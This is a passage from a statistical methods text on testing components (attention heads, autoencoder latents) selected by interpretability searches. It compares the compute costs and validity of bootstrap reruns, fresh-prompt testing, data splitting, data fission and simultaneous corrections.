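The figures in the last two rows apply if no run reuses another run's measurements. But bootstrap samples contain only the original prompts, so the researcher can save the measurement for each prompt in each version of the network, reuse it in later runs, and get exactly the same results. The first round of pruning then needs no new passes in any rerun. Later rounds need them only when a rerun reaches a partly pruned network that no earlier run reached. If 3,000 reruns reach 300 different networks, the total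 falls from 15 billion passes to about 150 million, and the time from 16 months to five days.

An analyst can't reuse measured effects across bootstrap samples if she replaces each head's output with its average over the sampled prompts. Each bootstrap sample changes that average, which changes all the effects, even in a plain sweep. She can avoid this by computing the average once, on separate text.

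Retraining an autoencoder has no such shortcut, although she can save the language model's activations and reuse them in every run. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 Small, whose activations are lists of 768 numbers, has 2 × 768 × 16,384 ≈ 25 million encoder and decoder weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. If she trains on a billion tokens, one run takes about 25 minutes and 3,000 runs take 52 days. With 131,000 latents and activations of 4,096 numbers, which suit a model like Llama 3 8B, 3,000 runs would take about six years. These estimates consider only the number of weights, and real training runs would probably be slower.

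Retraining matters most when a dictionary is trained on a few thousand sentences and then tested on the same sentences, and it takes much less compute in that case. If a researcher trains the GPT-2 autoencoder on 5,000 sentences of 20 tokens for 100 passes, one run takes about 15 seconds by the same calculation, and 3,000 runs take less than 13 hours. Deciding what counts as the same latent across runs is the harder problem here.

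The number of runs can depend on how many components an analyst tests. She can reuse the same bootstrap reruns for every component, because she only has to relabel them for each one. The method of Markovic and colleagues moves the data along a different line for each component, so it needs a new set of runs each time. At 1,000 runs per head, their method would need 20,000 runs for a circuit of 20 heads.

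The calibration test multiplies all this compute, because 2,000 repetitions with 3,000 reruns each require 6 million selector runs. That is easy for a sweep on recorded effects, but a search that patches afresh would take about 270 years on the 7-billion-parameter model. On GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads and 400 prompts, it would take about 200 days on one accelerator, or two days on 100. The first such experiment should probably use a model of that size.

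### How precise a simulated p-value is

A p-value estimated from n independent draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a chain, n is the effective number of draws. The table applies the rates that He and Liu measured for the cross-validated lasso to a true p-value of 0.05.

| Method | Effective draws from 20,000 runs | Standard error of the p-value | Runs for a standard error of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
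| Rejection sampling | about 1 | too few draws | 44 million |
| Pseudo-marginal | 58 | 0.029 | 650,000 |
| Correlated pseudo-marginal | 153 | 0.018 | 250,000 |

Rejection sampling would take about 2.3 million runs to produce even 100 draws, and the standard error for a p-value of 0.05 would still be 0.022. With 58 effective draws, a researcher cannot reliably tell a p-value of 0.05 from one of 0.01. If the true p-value is 0.01, more than half of all sets of 58 independent draws contain no value as large as the observed estimate.

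These rates come from estimating means, and a chain may be more or less efficient at estimating a tail probability. He and Liu also measured the error of the p-values directly. For the lasso with no signal, chains of 5,000 steps gave a median standard error of 0.041. This is about twice the standard error at a p-value of 0.05, because the standard error is larger for p-values further from 0 and 1, and most p-values under a true null hypothesis are further from both than 0.05 is.

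The rates come from a regression problem and may be very different for attention heads. They hardly matter for a plain sweep, because each run only compares 1,024 means and even 650,000 runs take seconds to minutes. A search on real prompts needs 512,000 forward passes per run, so 250,000 runs would take more than 11 years. Samplers are rarely an option for such a search anyway, because they need data with a chosen mean effect, which the search cannot supply.

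When the selection procedure cannot be written down, the selection probability π has to be learned from bootstrap runs, and there is no simple formula for the error of the resulting p-value. The researcher can estimate part of this error without running the selector again, by resampling the recorded pairs of summary statistic and label with replacement, refitting the classifier to each new training set, and recomputing the p-value. The spread in these p-values reflects the error from having too few runs, but not the error from a classifier that cannot represent π.

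She also does not need the same precision for every p-value. In the drop-the-losers example, the corrected p-value was 0.35, and a rough estimate is enough to show that it is not below 0.05. She should not stop an ordinary simulation as soon as the result looks clear, because its standard error assumes a fixed number of draws. Asiaee's intervals allow this kind of stopping, and they should work here too, since each independent draw either exceeds the observed estimate or does not. The simplest version has a half-width of

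√(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level and π is here the number 3.14159…. If the share of draws beyond the observed estimate stays near 0.35, the 95% interval excludes 0.05 after about 75 kept draws. Rejection sampling would take about 1,850 runs to produce them. For a p-value of 0.06, the same interval would need more than 100,000 draws. Asiaee's tighter intervals, which adapt to the variance of the data, needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in the paper's own experiments.

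### Cheaper reruns and the errors they introduce

Conditioning on a weaker event requires fewer runs and adds no error, provided the event suits the target. In the earlier circuit of 20 connections, each connection recurs in 90% of bootstrap runs. Collecting 100 runs that reproduce the whole circuit takes about 820 runs, compared with only about 110 for a single connection.

When the selector can run at any point on the line, choosing the query points well also reduces the number of runs needed. The p-value can be very sensitive to the location of the cut, the point where selection begins. In the drop-the-losers example, misplacing the cut by 0.1 standard errors would change the p-value from 0.35 to 0.28 or 0.44. An error of 0.01 standard errors changes it by less than 0.01. Over a range of eight standard errors, repeated halving locates the cut to within 0.01 in ten runs, whereas evenly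 spaced points would take 800. Halving assumes a single cut, so running the selector at a few additional points elsewhere on the line is a sensible precaution.

A surrogate selector replaces the real one in the reruns with something cheaper, such as attribution scores in place of patching effects. Write π̃ for the surrogate's selection probability. If π̃ is half of π everywhere, the factor cancels and the p-value is still correct. The harm comes from errors that vary with the estimate. If the ratio π̃/π always lies between 1 − e and 1 + e, the surrogate's p-value lies between

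p · (1 − e)/(1 + e) and p · (1 + e)/(1 − e).

With e = 0.1, a true p-value of 0.05 could come out anywhere from 0.041 to 0.061.

When selection has a hard cut, the surrogate moves the cut and the ratio has no useful bound. Suppose the researcher in the drop-the-losers example reruns the selection with attribution scores. The rivals' scores equal their patching effects, but the winner's mean score is 0.130 instead of 0.115. The winner's lead now seems larger, so the cut falls from 0.078 to 0.063 and the p-value falls from 0.35 to 0.18. If the winner's mean score is 0.100, the cut rises to 0.093 and the p-value rises to 0.76. An error of 13% in one score, in either direction, changes the p-value by about a factor of two.

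Correcting the worst attribution scores reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags components whose scores look unreliable and computes a second-order correction only for those.

| Model | Components corrected | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

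At least two thirds of the median error therefore remains. The median over all components may also differ greatly from the error for the few leading heads, whose scores decide the selection.

A surrogate is more useful when combined with some runs of the real selector. To estimate the share of bootstrap datasets on which a head wins, a researcher can run the surrogate on all of them and the real selector on a random subset. She then takes the surrogate's share and adds the average difference between the two labels in the subset (real minus surrogate). This removes the surrogate's bias, and most of the remaining random error comes from the differences. If the head wins half the time, the labels agree on 95% of datasets, and the disagreements are split equally between the two directions, the differences have a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the real labels. About 1,000 real runs then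 give the same precision as 5,000 without the surrogate. The multiscale bootstrap could use such an estimate directly, since it needs only selection frequencies.

She can also patch only the heads that could be selected. If only 30 of the 1,024 heads ever come close to selection, patching those 30 on 500 prompts in each of 3,000 reruns takes 45 million passes instead of 1.5 billion. Patching all the heads in a few reruns would show whether the shortlist leaves out a head that could be selected.

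Saving compute in the original sweep can make the reruns harder. Asiaee suggests that a researcher who scans many components could stop sampling those that are clearly worse than the rest. This reduces F, the compute used in the original sweep, but a component dropped early might have survived on another sample of prompts, and the researcher has no later measurements of it to use in the rerun. A sweep that measures every head on every prompt takes more compute at first, but all the reruns then take almost none.

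If a full sweep takes too much compute, the researcher can select a head by attribution instead and patch only that head. The reruns then repeat her exact selection procedure, so there is no surrogate error. On 500 prompts, selection takes the equivalent of about 2,000 forward passes and the test another 500, compared with 512,000 for the sweep. Errors in attribution may make her choose a less important head, but they do not by themselves invalidate the test of that head's patching effect.

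## Fresh prompts, data splitting and simultaneous tests as alternatives

A researcher can avoid the problem by testing the chosen head on prompts that played no part in choosing it. Testing one head on 500 new prompts takes about 1,500 forward passes, because each prompt needs an ordinary run, a run to supply the replacement activation, and a patched run. That is about 0.3% of the 512,000 passes in the sweep that found the head, or roughly four seconds on the accelerator assumed earlier. She doesn't need a summary statistic, an estimate of π or a program that repeats her search. This is a serious objection to the simulation methods, because most of their difficulties come from having to model or rerun the selector.

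### Testing on fresh prompts

The test on fresh prompts is valid because they are independent of the choice. For any head k with no effect,

P(reject H₀ for head k | the selector chose head k) = P(reject H₀ for head k) ≤ α.

In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines uses this argument to show that splitting is valid for every selection rule. The rule may include a person's judgement, as long as that person has not seen the fresh results.

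When prompts are easy to get, a corrected test on the old data adds very little. In the drop-the-losers example, the smooth cut used all 500 prompts and gave an interval of length 0.26, while the 100 fresh prompts alone gave 0.33. About 165 fresh prompts would match the 0.26 without any correction, and the extra 65 take about 200 forward passes.

The new prompts must also be worded independently of the first ones. Suppose the first 400 prompts come evenly from 20 templates, effects within a template have a correlation of 0.1 as before, and the researcher writes 500 new prompts from the same templates. If the winner's first mean was too high by 0.1, its new mean will be too high by about 0.07 on average, because the templates that raised the first mean also raise the second. She has to either use new templates or limit her claim to these 20.

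### Splitting a limited dataset

Sometimes there are no more prompts. If a model shows a behaviour on one prompt in 10,000, finding 500 new examples takes about 5 million runs, ten times as many as the sweep. Other datasets need labels from experts, or come from a fixed benchmark that nobody can extend. (If the claim is only about the benchmark's own prompts, the mean effect over them is known exactly and needs no test.)

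The researcher can then split the data she has. In *Statistical Inference After Variable Selection in Cox Models*, Schemet and Friedrich-Welz (2026) trace the common default of dividing it in half to simulations in linear regression. But splitting makes the selection less accurate and the test less powerful, as Liu and Panigrahi point out.

Suppose one of 50 independent heads has a true mean effect of 0.15, the others have none, and effects vary across prompts with variance 1. A sweep over 400 prompts selects the right head 76% of the time. A sweep over 200 selects it only 46% of the time, and a 5% test on the other 200 then detects its effect 68% of the time, so the researcher finds and confirms the right head in about 31% of cases. Selecting on 300 prompts and testing on 100 lowers this to about 28%.

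A random split can also leave one side with no relevant data. If a latent is active on 4 of 400 prompts, all four fall in the same half about 12% of the time. Neufeld and colleagues describe the same problem with regression trees, which divide observations into regions. A region with no test observations has an infinitely long confidence interval.

### Dividing each observation by adding noise

Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, divide the information in each observation instead of dividing the observations. For a normal estimate X with mean θ and known variance σ², the researcher draws noise Z with mean 0 and the same variance, and computes

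f = X + τZ and g = X − Z/τ.

Both f and g have mean θ. Their covariance is Var(X) − Var(Z) = 0, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. Selecting on f and testing on g therefore requires no correction. The constant τ determines how the information is divided, with a share 1/(1 + τ²) going to selection.

Data fission is the general term for splitting data into two parts, which may be dependent, while data thinning requires the parts to be independent. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that fission and thinning are equivalent up to scale for normal data with known variance.

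In an ordinary patching sweep, fission gains little over splitting. With τ = 1, each noisy mean from 400 prompts has variance 2/400, the same as a mean from 200 prompts. Fission helps more when a few observations matter a great deal, because it uses every observation in both steps. All four prompts that activate the rare latent would count in the selection and in the test.

However, this guarantee requires the mean effect to be normally distributed. With so few active prompts, it is far from normal, so f and g can be dependent even when they are uncorrelated. The guarantee also requires the added noise to have variance σ². If the researcher uses s² instead, the covariance of f and g is σ² − s². Suppose she treats 400 prompts from 20 templates as independent. The true variance of the mean is 2.9 times what she assumes, so with τ = 1 the two parts have a correlation of 0.49, and much of the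 luck that helped the winner get selected carries over into the test.

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, found a similar failure in clustering. The right amount of noise depends on the variance within each true cluster, which the analyst cannot estimate without knowing the clusters. When the researchers set the noise using the overall variance and the algorithm split one true cluster in two, tests for a difference between the halves rejected too often.

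The outcome may also be a yes or no, such as whether patching changes the model's answer. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a single yes-or-no outcome cannot be split into two independent, informative parts. The researcher can instead create dependent parts by flipping each answer with a known probability p, selecting on the resulting answers, and testing the original answers given the resulting ones. If p is 0.2 and an original answer has a 30% chance of being "yes", that chance rises to 63% when the resulting answer is "yes" and falls to 10% when it is "no".

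The test has to use these conditional probabilities. An earlier analysis that ignored them did not control the error rate in 2,000 simulated datasets where no predictor had an effect. The corrected logistic regression gave uniform p-values. If the prompts are independent, though, splitting them is simpler.

Fission also requires a selector that can run on noisy numbers, which again rules out greedy pruning and autoencoder training. No known method of adding noise to a prompt divides its information this way.

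### One cutoff for every component on a list

A simultaneous test uses all the data for both steps and protects every possible choice from a fixed list. Let θ̂ₖ be the estimated effect of component k, θₖ its true effect and σₖ its standard error. The researcher finds a cutoff c with

P( maxₖ (θ̂ₖ − θₖ)/σₖ > c ) ≤ α,

and declares a component's effect positive only if its estimate exceeds c standard errors. A false claim about any component would require the maximum to exceed c. It therefore doesn't matter how she chose the component, or whether she looked at every result first.

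The Bonferroni correction tests each of K components at an error rate of α/K. It requires a valid test for each component but no assumption about dependence between their estimates. The last column below shows the number of prompts needed to detect the same effect 90% of the time, as a multiple of the number needed for a component named in advance.

| Components on the list | One-sided 5% cutoff, in standard errors | Prompts needed |
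|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 50 | 3.09 | 2.2 times |
| 1,024 | 3.90 | 3.1 times |
| 16,384 | 4.52 | 3.9 times |

The cutoff rises slowly as the list grows, so a longer list takes relatively few extra prompts. If the researcher might choose among four outcome measures as well as 1,024 heads, the list has 4,096 entries and the cutoff rises from 3.90 to 4.22.

Bonferroni is nearly exact for independent estimates but too strict when they are correlated. The researcher can find a better cutoff with the bootstrap, using only the table of recorded effects. She resamples the prompts, keeping all the effects from one prompt together, and calculates how many standard errors each head's new mean lies above its original mean. She records the largest of these 1,024 numbers, repeats the whole procedure thousands of times, and takes the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff. The largest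 deviation is usually smaller when the heads' estimates rise and fall together. The cutoff would be about 3.5 if every pair of heads had a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.6 if the correlation were 0.9.

This bootstrap relies on the far tail of the distribution. For a related regression method, García Rasines gives a large-sample guarantee that requires (log p)⁷ to be small compared with the number of observations, where p is the number of predictors. With p = 1,024, (log p)⁷ is about 770,000, far more than our 400 prompts. The condition is asymptotic, so the bootstrap may still work well at this sample size, but the theorem gives little assurance that it will. Rarely active latents are a particular concern.

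The list can even contain components that nobody measured. Consider the earlier search that removes 10 of 100 edges. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose the edges, and the researcher needs to measure only the network she reports. Suppose she records whether this network answers each of 400 independent prompts correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of values between 0 and 1, the margin that covers all the possible networks is

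√(log(1.7 × 10¹³ / 0.05) / (2 × 400)) ≈ 0.20.

If the pruned network answers 95% of the prompts correctly, its true accuracy is at least about 75%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds whether the components were chosen by greedy pruning or by hand, and it requires no reruns. The margin is wide, but many claims about circuits would still hold.

### What simultaneous tests cost and guarantee

A simultaneous correction protects against every possible selection rule, including rules that nobody would use. García Rasines proves that intervals cover the selected target under every rule only if they cover all the targets at once. The proof uses a rule that always picks a target its interval fails to cover, if there is one. A researcher who knows her selection rule can use a less conservative correction, but one who relied on her own judgement may be unable to narrow the set of rules she must correct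 for.

The guarantee is also weaker than selective Type I error control. In Neufeld and colleagues' simulation with one real effect, nominal 90% Bonferroni intervals covered the selected candidate's mean 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected.

The earlier example with 50 heads shows how the alternatives compare. These figures are calculated, for one-sided tests at the 5% level.

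| Procedure | Right head wins | Right head wins and passes the test | False rejections when a wrong head wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select on 200 prompts, test on the other 200 | 46% | 31% | 5% |
| Truncated normal test on all 400 | 76% | 41% | 5% |
| Bonferroni test on all 400 | 76% | 46% | 13% |
| Select on 400, test on 400 fresh prompts | 76% | 69% | 5% |

The Bonferroni test confirms the right head more often than the truncated normal test, but it is wrong more often when a head with no effect wins. A wrong head wins in 24% of samples, so the Bonferroni test's overall rate of false claims is only 3%. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants a guarantee for the head she names or for her procedure as a whole. Both tests do better than data splitting in this example, and fresh prompts do better than all three. In simulations with regression trees, Neufeld and colleagues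 found that conditional intervals using all the data could be extremely wide when the signal was weak. Their median length fell below that of intervals from splitting only as the signal grew stronger.

*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) makes simultaneous inference less conservative by correcting only for components that could plausibly have been selected. The method uses a small part ν of the error rate α to find these components and the rest to build a simultaneous interval for them. When the selector picks the largest of several estimates with equal standard errors, a component is plausible if its estimate is within 4q of the largest, where q is the simultaneous two-sided margin at level ν.

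With 1,024 heads, α = 0.05 and ν = 0.005, 4q is about 18 standard errors. If only three heads fall within that distance, the margin around the winner's effect shrinks from 4.06 standard errors to 2.43. If all the heads fall within it, they all remain plausible, and the method returns the ordinary simultaneous interval. The method's interval is never wider than that.

This is less independent of the selector, because the researcher has to know which components it could return on nearby data. That is easy for a ranking of means but difficult for greedy pruning. Another method, the zoom correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), produces an interval that covers both the selected candidate's true effect and the largest true effect among all candidates. A researcher can use it to estimate how strong the best head is, even if she has picked the wrong one.

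### Keeping the dictionary fixed

Fresh data are especially useful with sparse autoencoders. Suppose a researcher trains a dictionary on 5,000 sentences and uses the same sentences to find an interesting latent. A corrected test on those sentences would require training thousands of new dictionaries and deciding which of their latents match the original. She can instead freeze the encoder and decoder and measure the latent's effect on 500 new sentences. Given the training text and the seed, the latent is a fixed pair of vectors. The new sentences had no influence on it, so the ordinary test is valid. This takes about 1,500 runs of the language model, and the autoencoder adds very little computation.

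The test sentences must not have been used to train the dictionary or in the search. Holding out 500 sentences is enough if they are independent of the other 4,500 and are set aside before training, because the dictionary is fitted to the sentences it is trained on.

The resulting claim is only that this latent, in this dictionary, has a positive mean effect on sentences of this kind. It does not imply that another training run would produce the same latent, or that the latent is a natural unit of the model's computation. The narrow claim is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to monitor or suppress a behaviour will use this particular dictionary, so other dictionaries hardly matter.

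If the researcher also wants to claim that the latent recurs, she can study that separately with far fewer training runs. Suppose she fixes a matching rule, trains ten dictionaries with new seeds, and finds a match in every one. The 95% lower confidence bound for the recurrence rate is then 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. This bound accounts for variation between seeds on the same text. To account for variation in the text too, she would have to draw new training sentences for each run.

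A simultaneous test works for a published dictionary because its latents form a fixed list. If the dictionary is trained on the test sentences, other sentences would have produced other latents, so the test would have to cover every latent that training could return. For a quantity that is linear in the latent's direction, such as the average gradient along it, Scheffé's method covers all directions at once. In 768 dimensions with a known covariance matrix, its two-sided 95% cutoff is about 29 standard errors.

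### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how many prompts are available, then on how much compute it takes to rerun the selector and on whether the list of components was fixed in advance.

1. If more prompts of the same kind are available, select on the existing ones and test on fresh ones. This covers most patching sweeps on synthetic tasks, and most searches through a dictionary.
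2. If prompts are scarce and the selector can be rerun at little cost, use a corrected test on all the data. A sweep over a table of recorded effects is the clearest case. The selector must be a program, and the assumptions about the summary statistic and the null distribution must be plausible.
3. If the selector would take too long to rerun or included a person's judgement, but the list was fixed in advance, use a simultaneous test. It is also a reasonable alternative in the second case for a researcher who needs only an overall guarantee.
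4. If the selector cannot be rerun and there is no fixed list, split the data before the search begins. An autoencoder trained on a small set of labelled cases belongs here, unless retraining is fast and the researcher has a satisfactory rule for matching latents.

A researcher who expects prompts to be scarce should choose between these methods before she looks at the results. If she uses every prompt in a search she cannot repeat, and has no fixed list of candidates to correct for, she will need new data for a valid test.
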